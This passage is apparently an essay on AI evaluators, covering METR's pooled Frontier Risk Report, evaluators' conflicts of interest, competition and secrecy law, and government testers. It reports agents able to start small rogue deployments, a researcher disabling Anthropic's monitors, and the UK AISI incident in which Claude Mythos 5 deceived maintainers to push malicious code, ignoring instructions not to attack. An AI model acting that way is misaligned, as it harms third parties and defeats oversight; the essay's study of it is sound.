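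The difference in methods hardly matters if the aim is to make each lab safer, because OpenAI benefits from facing a better attacker, but it does matter once customers, investors or regulators start ranking the labs. An evaluator could correct for this by retesting Anthropic with the newer methods, but that would take more weeks on site. It would be quicker to test every lab in the same period with the same tests and save any new ideas for the next round.

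### The Frontier Risk Report

METR came close to such a comparison in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR carried out the assessment in February and March. It had said in its 2025 progress report that it planned to combine assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry.

METR assessed the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm within an AI company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, METR organised its six key findings around means, motive and opportunity: what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they could get away with it. To measure what they could do, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

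METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) gives the main conclusions for the four companies together. The companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

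Readers lose little from pooling when a finding is true of all four companies. For example, METR relied on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training would affect how far anyone can trust that reasoning. But METR also found that the companies' monitoring was of "variable quality". A customer choosing between the four, or an employee wondering whether to worry, would want to know whose was worst, and METR does not identify that company in its summary.

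METR also drew on incidents of agents deceiving users or exceeding their instructions. Some came from public documents, where anyone could look up the developer, and the companies had reported others to METR privately. Pooling probably made private reporting easier, since a company would not want an incident it had kept quiet to be published beside its name.

Anthropic was named as the company whose monitoring a METR researcher attacked for three weeks. The researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Anthropic allowed a deeper inspection than the other three companies, and its weaknesses were described in public as a result. If this happens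 regularly, labs will have a reason to offer only the kind of access whose findings are pooled with those of other labs.

The companies had the right to redact their non-public information. They also had a "silent exit", which let a company withdraw before publication without the public learning that it had taken part.

The silent exit probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for an untried exercise, because a lab that disliked its private report could leave without publicity. But readers can't know whether the four named companies were the only ones to start. If a fifth had left because its results were alarming, the published conclusions would cover only the four safer companies and make the industry look better than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but that doesn't rule it out, since a well-designed silent exit would leave no public trace.

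METR could have published the number of companies that started, without naming any that left. With so few frontier labs, however, even the number would help outsiders guess which ones had left. If five had started, and outsiders thought only three other companies were plausible candidates, they would suspect each of those three. A better solution might be to let companies leave silently until they receive their private reports, but not afterwards. They could then back out quietly over the terms or the workload, but not over the results.

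METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process. It had no legal power to demand access and would want the same companies to take part again. Readers therefore have reason to look closely at METR's discretionary choices, such as which redactions to mention and how to word a criticism. They can't tell from the acknowledgment alone how much difference this pressure made.

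### The second round

METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, which appears to be its study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the change.

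The Anthropic study covered only one company, so METR could not obscure the company's identity by reporting on several together and had to redact heavily instead. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR had been able to state its conclusions without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Readers of the Anthropic study know which company each conclusion is about but can check much less of the reasoning.

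Naming Anthropic let METR disagree with it in public. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. That criticism would have meant little in a pooled report, because each lab sets its own thresholds.

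METR also published a lighter review that autumn, under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. METR does not seem to have published a second comparison of several labs. If METR again let companies withdraw without disclosing it, outsiders could not tell whether other companies had started and withdrawn.

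### How anonymous is "one of four companies"?

Suppose Lab A was one of four named participants in a pooled report, and the evaluator wrote, referring to Lab A, that "at one of the four companies, a model switched off its monitoring". An outsider with no other information would give each company a one in four chance of being the one described. Each of the other three participants knows that it is not that company, so it would give each of its rivals a one in three chance.

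A public fact can change these probabilities. One of the innocent companies might announce that it doesn't yet let agents run long tasks internally, which rules it out. Or Lab A might delay a launch to "improve oversight", and people might judge that a company with this flaw is three times as likely to do so as a company without it. In that case, an outsider gives Lab A a weight of three and each of the other three companies a weight of one, so Lab A's probability is 3/(3+1+1+1), or one half. An innocent participant leaves itself out and gets 3/(3+1+1), or three fifths.

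| What else people know | Outsider's probability that it is Lab A | Probability for an innocent participant still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A public fact rules out one innocent company | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Public facts rule out two innocent companies | 1/2 | Certain |
| Lab A's delay, three times as likely if it has the flaw | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The innocent companies can supply such facts themselves. They are also under suspicion, so they have good reason to deny the story. After two honest denials, the third innocent company knows that it was Lab A, and outsiders have narrowed it down to two. After the third denial, everyone knows. Lab A could lie, but if it refuses to comment while the others deny the story, its silence identifies it almost as clearly as a confession would.

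How much pooling hides also depends on how many companies have the problem. If the evaluator had written "three of the four", an outsider would give each company a probability of three in four, and the one unaffected company would know that all its rivals had the problem. With only two participants, an unaffected company that read "one of two" would know the other was affected. If the evaluator's only clients were Lab A and Lab B, pooling could hide nothing about Lab A from Lab B.

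Averages can also reveal confidential figures. Suppose the evaluator reports that the four companies monitor 60% of their agents' activity on average. Lab A, whose own figure is 90%, can work out that the other three average 50%. If Lab A leaves before the next report and nothing else changes, the published average falls to 50%. Anyone who knows that Lab A has left can then multiply 60 by four, subtract three times 50, and get Lab A's 90%. An evaluator that reports regularly must therefore be careful with exact figures whenever the group changes.

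Pooling can still protect confidentiality against journalists, customers and others who know little about the labs, provided several companies fit the description and few public facts distinguish them. It works much less well against rival labs, because they know their own results and tend to hear industry gossip. Yet labs most want to keep commercial secrets from their rivals.

Pooling findings anonymously protects companies only against harm that comes from being named. Anonymity makes an embarrassing incident less damaging, but a training method is just as useful to a rival whoever invented it, so "one of four companies found that this method works" gives away nearly everything. An evaluator can therefore pool incidents and weaknesses but has to leave out trade secrets entirely.

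Leaving out detail makes it harder for labs to improve safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies need to understand one another's safety practices well enough to copy them and find out whether they work. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, says that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough. A lab with poor monitoring would learn very little about how to improve from a pooled statement that monitoring varies in quality. It would learn more from a detailed account of one good system, and a lab that is proud of its system may well be happy to be named.

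### Competition law

Competition law, or antitrust law, limits what rival companies may tell each other. If two labs discussed their prices or launch dates, they could each compete less hard, and their customers would lose out. The exchange may still be illegal if a shared supplier or adviser passes the information between them, which lawyers call a "hub and spoke" arrangement.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on companies' liability for a shared adviser's conduct in *VM Remonts* (2016). Three companies had bid to supply food to schools in a Latvian city. An employee of a contractor working on all three bids used one company's offer to set the other two slightly lower. The court held that a company could be liable for such conduct if it controlled the adviser, if it knew its competitors' and the adviser's aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct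 and accepted the risk.

Evaluators now learn facts that matter a good deal to competition, even though sharing safety test results is very different from rigging a bid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic, which includes the computing power used for different kinds of training, internal models' benchmark scores, and forecasts of a future model's performance. A rival that knew these could judge how soon it needed to release its own next model, or how much it could charge in the meantime.

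In the hypothetical case, the evaluator might tell Lab B that Lab A will probably delay its launch to fix its monitoring. Lab B could then take longer over its own model or put off a price cut. People worried about an AI race might welcome the extra time, but a competition authority could see two rivals adjusting their plans through a shared adviser. A similar problem arises if labs want to slow down for safety reasons. Each can announce its own decision publicly, as Cotra notes OpenAI and Anthropic have done with some of their training. An evaluator that privately told each lab what the other intended would help them coordinate.

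Private reports to labs need particular care. A lab can safely learn how its own model performed, but "you came third of four" also tells it something about its rivals. If the figures come from unreleased models, the evaluator should probably compare them only with public models. Charnock and colleagues suggest physically separating on-site evaluators from operations unrelated to the assessment, which would help keep them from seeing, and later passing on, sales forecasts or pricing plans.

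American regulators once had a fairly exact rule for how hospitals and other healthcare providers could exchange information about prices and costs. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to draw on at least five providers, no provider could account for more than a quarter of it, and readers could not be able to identify any provider's figures. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew this policy in 2023, and the department called it too permissive about information sharing.

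The policy never applied to AI, and METR's Frontier Risk Report was about safety, not prices. Still, the policy is a useful guide to how much pooling and delay regulators used to think was enough. By that standard, the report covered too few companies, with four, and came out too soon, about seven weeks after the assessment period. An evaluator could easily wait longer, but it might struggle to find a fifth frontier lab willing to take part.

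Delaying publication protects launch dates better than facts about training, which can stay useful for years. It also makes warnings less timely. METR expected the danger from rogue agents to grow within months, so three-month-old findings could already understate it. An evaluator could instead publish its conclusions about risk promptly and hold back launch plans and detailed performance figures until the models are released. Publishing to everyone at once is also safer than briefing the labs privately, because customers and regulators learn the same facts as the competing labs.

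## Evaluators with financial ties to one lab

An evaluator can treat every lab alike in what it publishes and still have a reason to favour one of them. Suppose that a month after testing Lab A's model, the evaluator sells a large stake to Lab B. Even if its staff tell Lab B nothing, Lab B may now influence who runs the evaluator and which projects it takes on, and some of the staff may move to Lab B remembering Lab A's training method. Nobody has broken the confidentiality agreement, but Lab A would have shared much less if it had expected the sale. A major funder or a likely next employer can have a similar influence without owning a stake.

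### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3, its newest model at the time, had scored just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

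According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published this account, after OpenAI had announced o3's score. Epoch did not say how much OpenAI paid.

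The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring them, but many never heard. The Decoder puts their number at more than 60 and reports that most expected only Epoch to use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised after a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

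OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3, and no public evidence contradicts him. But OpenAI could study a test that Epoch also meant to run on models from OpenAI's rivals, and Epoch could not show those rivals the problems without OpenAI's written permission. A lab can learn from the problems which kinds of mathematics to work on, even if it never trains on them.

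Epoch can use the holdout set to check for an unfair advantage. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the other 50, it has probably seen the solutions. But with a sample of only 50, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would usually score between about 13% and 37% by chance, so Epoch could detect a large advantage but not a modest one. OpenAI also has the wording of the 50 problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

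### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI mainly sells training data. It pays people to label data and to write and grade the answers that labs use to train their models. It also builds benchmarks, and in February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, chose Scale as its first outside evaluator. Labs could volunteer their models for Scale to test, and could decide whether to share the results with the institute.

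That June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in non-voting shares, which valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI group but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale said it was still independent and would keep protecting its customers' data.

Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and had expected to spend about $200 million in 2025. OpenAI confirmed that it was also winding down its work with Scale, but said it had started doing so before the Meta deal. There was no public evidence that Scale had leaked anything. But a lab's orders reveal its plans, since a lab that suddenly wants thousands of difficult chemistry questions is probably training a model to do chemistry.

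Neither Scale nor the institute appears to have said publicly what happened to Scale's government role. If the arrangement had continued unchanged, Google would have had to give an unreleased model to a company half owned by Meta to have it tested that way. Testing was voluntary, so Google could have declined, and the government would have lost the results.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo makes software that attacks AI applications to find weaknesses such as data leaks. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company, subject to the usual closing conditions. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for corporate AI agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier valuation of $119 million after a $22 million funding round.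 Promptfoo had 23 employees, but more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used its tools.

In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised customers that the software would stay open source, that support would continue, and that Promptfoo would still work with many companies' models. OpenAI also pledged to keep the current licence, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

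These promises protect customers from losing a tool, but neither announcement covers what happens to their confidential test results. A bank that tests an application built on Anthropic's Claude produces a record of how Claude fails at real work, which OpenAI would find useful. The bank can keep that record to itself by running the open-source version on its own computers, but if Promptfoo holds a copy, the bank has to rely on its contract to keep it confidential.

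OpenAI may buy more security firms. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks with Trail of Bits. The firm's staff audited Meta's enclave system for WhatsApp, so they know a good deal about how a rival of OpenAI protects its data.

### Goodfire, Accenture and METR

Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI embedded in November 2026, has ties to two competing labs. It named Anthropic among the investors in its $50 million funding round of April 2025. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a later round of $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to understand the security breaches that OpenAI's AI had caused, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup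 That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

At $5 billion, Goodfire would be worth four times its earlier valuation. OpenAI could make another offer, so Goodfire's shareholders have a reason to want OpenAI to be pleased with the assessment. If Anthropic still holds its Goodfire shares, it would also profit from a sale. Until then, it would own part of a company that studies the inside of its rival's models.

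According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Labs need that kind of help, and Goodfire may do it very well, but a favourable report from Transluce deserves more weight than one from Goodfire. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and, as far as anyone has reported, is not a takeover target.

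Accenture has a different conflict, because it earns money by helping other companies use Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would be criticising a product their colleagues recommend to clients. In its open letter, AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the lab, a condition Accenture can hardly meet. Accenture also works with OpenAI, so it has confidentiality problems similar to METR's, on a much larger scale.

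METR takes no money from labs, so its ties are mostly personal. For example, a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to someone who later joined the OpenAI foundation's board. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out two other ties in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there, and a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. METR disclosed the job talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. Still, a job at Anthropic just before its IPO could have been worth a great deal of money.

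### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. It includes a checklist about the conditions of an evaluation, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so an evaluator leads the body that sets the rules for evaluators. This is common in young professions, and the people doing the work often know it best, but it is a good reason to read the rules closely.

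Under AEF-1, a lab must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator testing its system. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake in the evaluator held by a competitor of the lab. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 bars only the lab under test from controlling the evaluator. Scale could therefore have tested a Google model under AEF-1 while Meta owned 49% of Scale, provided Scale disclosed the stake. Goodfire could likewise assess OpenAI with Anthropic as a shareholder. This gap is serious for evaluators that serve competing labs, because a lab that controls its rival's evaluator might get the rival's secrets, as well as the flattering report it might get by controlling its own.

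The employment question also doesn't cover people who have just left a lab or are about to join one. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well as the present; *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. No question on the checklist would reveal that an evaluator had given his shares to his sister. Adding a few questions would be easy, and METR has already shown that an evaluator can disclose more than the checklist asks for.

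Bak-Coleman goes further and says industry has captured the evaluations. The ties he lists show that readers could go through a completed AEF-1 checklist and miss a conflict they would want to know about. They don't establish capture, because he gives no example of a tie that changed a finding.

### Pay and revenue limits

The open letter's ban on payment that depends on findings is an obvious rule to adopt but would have changed little in these cases, because nobody has reported a fee that rose with a good result. The rewards that matter, such as another contract, a job or a takeover offer, tend to come later and without a written promise. Bak-Coleman also includes future access to models, which even an unpaid evaluator needs.

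A limit on revenue from any one client would make it easier for an evaluator to withstand losing that client. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company pays more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, and the firm must eventually resign if this continues. But an evaluator paid equally by five labs would get 20% of its income from each, and would need seven such clients to get below 15%. There are so few frontier labs that an evaluator could meet this limit only if much of its income came from elsewhere.

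A 15% limit on revenue from any one client can also flag the wrong company. Google accounted for about 17% of Scale's 2024 revenue of about $870 million, so the limit would have flagged Google as a client that Scale might favour, but the trouble came from Meta's purchase of shares. Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, would fall well under the limit despite its business with Anthropic.

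Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a lab can't shop around for a favourable auditor. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier labs pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to fund and accredit evaluators. If such a fund had commissioned FrontierMath, OpenAI would not have needed to own the problems. However, a fund could not have stopped Scale's owners from selling to Meta. Labs that run the fund together could also withhold money from an evaluator they all disliked, so somebody else should decide who gets it.

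### Recusal and public registers

Recusal, in which a person with a conflict stays out of the work it affects, suits individual ties well. American law bars federal employees from working on official matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with, and METR could apply the same rule to its own staff. The associations that write American heart treatment guidelines use a milder version that lets panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote. An evaluator could similarly let a specialist with shares in a lab explain a technical point but not judge that lab's risks. In AI evaluation, though, the specialist should not see a competing lab's secrets either.

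Recusing individual employees does not remove a conflict of interest that belongs to the whole organisation. Even if Scale had taken every employee with Meta shares off a test of Google's model, Meta would still have owned 49% of Scale.

A public register of conflicts would have helped most in the FrontierMath case. The mathematicians could have decided whether to work for OpenAI's benefit, and readers could have judged o3's score with the funding in mind. But a register works only if the evaluator refuses any contract that lets a funder keep its name secret. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory, so that a small evaluator would not have to persuade each lab to allow it.

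Some ties are hard to publish promptly. Takeover talks are usually secret, and an employee who applies for a job elsewhere may not want her colleagues to know. The register can also reveal whose model an evaluator is testing. If a new entry says that one researcher's husband works at Google and that she has withdrawn from a current project, readers will guess that the model is Google's. The evaluator could instead tell the lab at once and publish the details with its report.

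### Change-of-ownership clauses

If a rival buys an evaluator's shares, the evaluator is usually still the same legal company, and its confidentiality agreements stay in force. A lab that wants more protection needs a change-of-control clause, which could require the evaluator to warn the lab before a sale, stop work on the lab's models, and return or delete the lab's confidential material before the buyer takes over.

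Many such clauses count a deal as a sale only if the buyer acquires more than half of the voting shares. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale, in non-voting shares, would not have triggered them. A clause for AI evaluators should apply when a competing lab buys any sizeable stake in the evaluator, and perhaps also when it hires the evaluator's chief executive.

Prospective buyers often inspect a company's contracts and records before they commit, so a clause that applies only on the day of the sale would take effect too late to stop a rival from reading them. The agreement should therefore keep a lab's material out of those inspections. Promptfoo's larger customers could probably negotiate such terms, but a small business that signed up online would have to accept the standard ones.

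Deletion would also stop anyone outside Lab A from rechecking the evaluator's results. A neutral custodian could instead keep a sealed copy of the records and release it only to a court, a regulator or an evaluator that both labs accept. The researcher who found the flaw would still remember it, so the clause would also need a limit on what she could work on for the evaluator's new owner.

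## Government testers and the information labs give them

No lab can buy a share of a government institute the way Meta bought almost half of Scale AI. However, other government departments, foreign allies or the electorate may want to know what government testers have learned.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, depend on the labs' consent because they cannot demand a model or stop its release. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers.

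### What the UK and US institutes receive

CAISI has agreements with five labs. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Labs frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

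Evaluators from across the government, not only CAISI's staff, can take part in testing these models, and they give feedback through a group of national security experts from several agencies. A lab that lends CAISI a model may therefore be showing it to agencies it has never dealt with. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST expects them to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which is a much broader purpose than finding out whether one model is safe.

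The UK institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for longer than with most other labs. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft, announced on the same day as CAISI's. By July 2026 the institute was attacking the software that frontier labs use to monitor their own models, so it now also learns about the labs' internal defences. OpenAI says that from May to August 2025 the institute tried to break prototype safeguards against biological misuse, then tried again after OpenAI strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week.

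Government institutes share some of this access across borders. The British and American institutes agreed to share access to models when they became partners in April 2024. Later that year, they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British institute's 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart covers research findings.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes rules for sharing evaluation findings. The public would get enough to understand a result but no help in misusing the model. Trusted governments could get more sensitive details under suitable controls, and developers might need all the findings, including the vulnerabilities. An evaluator could send a method for defeating a model's safeguards to other members of an international network of government evaluators, which includes the safety unit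 of the European AI Office. A weakness that a lab voluntarily showed to one government could therefore reach a regulator that can fine the lab, unless the lab's agreement prevented this.

Outsiders can't check what the agreements allow, because NIST announced them without publishing their text. The UK government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are broad, non-binding statements of intent, not testing contracts. The detailed terms do not appear to be public, including who approves a publication, which allies may see a result and how long the institute keeps its transcripts.

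### Secrecy law

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. A CAISI employee who leaked a lab's training method could go to prison for up to a year and would have to be dismissed, while a METR researcher who did the same would probably face a lawsuit. The exception for authorised disclosures leaves room for CAISI to share findings with other agencies. The Act is aimed at people who are federal employees when they make the disclosure, so ordinary trade secret law is the main restraint on someone who has left CAISI for a lab.

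Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab's description of its training method would qualify.

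A test score is harder to protect, because CAISI produces it itself. The lab could argue that the score reveals something about the model it supplied, but it might lose. Congress closed this gap for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The federal laboratory can protect the results for up to five years if they would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the partner supplied them. Few people will still care about a model's score by then. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is a CRADA, but NIST did not say in its May announcement whether the agreements with the labs are too.

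Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 creates a similar division. Section 41 exempts information the government received in confidence, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court could act on. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, but officials must decide whether the public interest favours disclosure.

Suppose the UK institute had found the flaw in Lab A's model, and a journalist asked for the results after the launch. The training method would fall under section 41. The results would be the institute's own work, so officials would probably have to rely on section 43 and explain why Lab A's commercial interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing that the model switches off its monitoring. They could also cite national security. Records from the intelligence agencies, or relating to them, have a separate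 absolute exemption.

Britain has no general equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. An official who leaked a lab's secrets to a rival would risk dismissal and a claim for breach of confidence, but the Official Secrets Act 1989 mostly covers security, defence, foreign relations and crime.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act sets confidentiality rules for the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would seem to include outside contractors. They must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it. They may still exchange information with other European authorities and issue warnings. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. It is unclear whether the UK institute could receive information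 this way, since it is not a regulator.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK institute was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. To measure the most they could do, it gave them access to the real internet and switched off the labs' safeguards against cyber misuse, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project unrelated to the test, and it deceived the project's maintainers about who was asking. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

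UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Knowledge of the incident spread in stages:

| Date (2026) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| July 25–28 | People reviewing the project's code saw that a contribution looked malicious, but had no reason to connect it with a government test |
| July 28 | The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers; staff traced them to the test and stopped every run within about an hour |
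| By August 4 | GitHub, which hosts the project, learned of the activity from the institute and helped it notify affected users |
| August 4 | The public learned which models were involved, but not which project |
| October 23 | The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour |

The institute told GitHub before it told the public, which left time to clean up and warn people. It published within a week of discovering the incident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares this with two other cases that summer. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI identified them as its own. Anthropic discovered in July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests, in incidents dating back to April. The UK institute was quicker, but somewhat lucky. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its general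 security monitoring raised the alarm only after up to three days of activity.

The August report also included an awkward comparison between two competitors. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). These figures are not a reliable ranking, because faulty instructions in some runs made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. The institute still published them within days and named the models. A private evaluator whose contract gave both labs a right of approval might have waited much longer.

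Lowenstein Sandler describes the August report as partly redacted, and the institute did not name the software project, which spared its maintainers further attention. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office did not immediately answer when asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act. The Record says the Cabinet Office oversees the institute, but the institute's website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

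### What the institute and Anthropic published in October

The institute learned more about Mythos 5 from investigating the incident than it had from the original test. In August it had only summaries of the model's reasoning, written by a smaller Anthropic model, and it warned that these might not be faithful. For the October study, it had the full reasoning of every model it analysed, including OpenAI's.

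*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute and Anthropic shared the records. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. This arrangement created an information barrier within both organisations and let the institute base its published results on the complete text.

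The institute's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the notes Mythos 5 used to remember its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. After 16 edits, the model still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm someone real and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where the models said an attack would cause real harm.

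One possible explanation is that Mythos 5's alignment training worked well for direct questions but less well for long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues could not test this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The cooperation between the two organisations covered raw reasoning and complete transcripts, but not training details, which are the kind of secret labs guard most closely.

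Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the main transcript in depth and then the other eight in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

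This disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to trust those newer models. In a joint report, the lab and the government tester might have settled on vaguer wording, and readers would not have known that the two interpreted the improvement differently.

### Reporting on one's own test

The institute was investigating an accident it had helped cause. It had an interest in presenting the episode as a discovery about Mythos 5, while Anthropic would benefit from presenting it as a badly controlled test. Anthropic told Axios on the day of the disclosure that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

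The institute was fairly frank about its own part. It acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, that some of its instructions were wrong, and that it had never told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. It then began searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behaviour and said it would require staff to justify internet access. In the same report, it also described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a self-assessment that deserves less weight than its admissions.

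After an accident, a tester needs to notify the people affected, the platform, the labs and the public, roughly in that order, and then let someone else examine the records. The institute did well at notifying people, and it is giving METR the transcripts and access needed for an independent review. METR can handle confidential material, but it receives funding from the institute and free model access from the labs. It could address this by disclosing these ties in the review and publishing it without the institute's or the labs' approval.

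### Testers without the power to punish

OpenAI's weekly exchanges with the UK institute illustrate what labs will show a tester that cannot punish them. The institute saw unfinished safeguards that OpenAI expected it to break. If the institute could also have fined OpenAI for weak safeguards, the company's lawyers would probably have wanted to withhold them until they were finished, and the institute would have had less chance to improve them.

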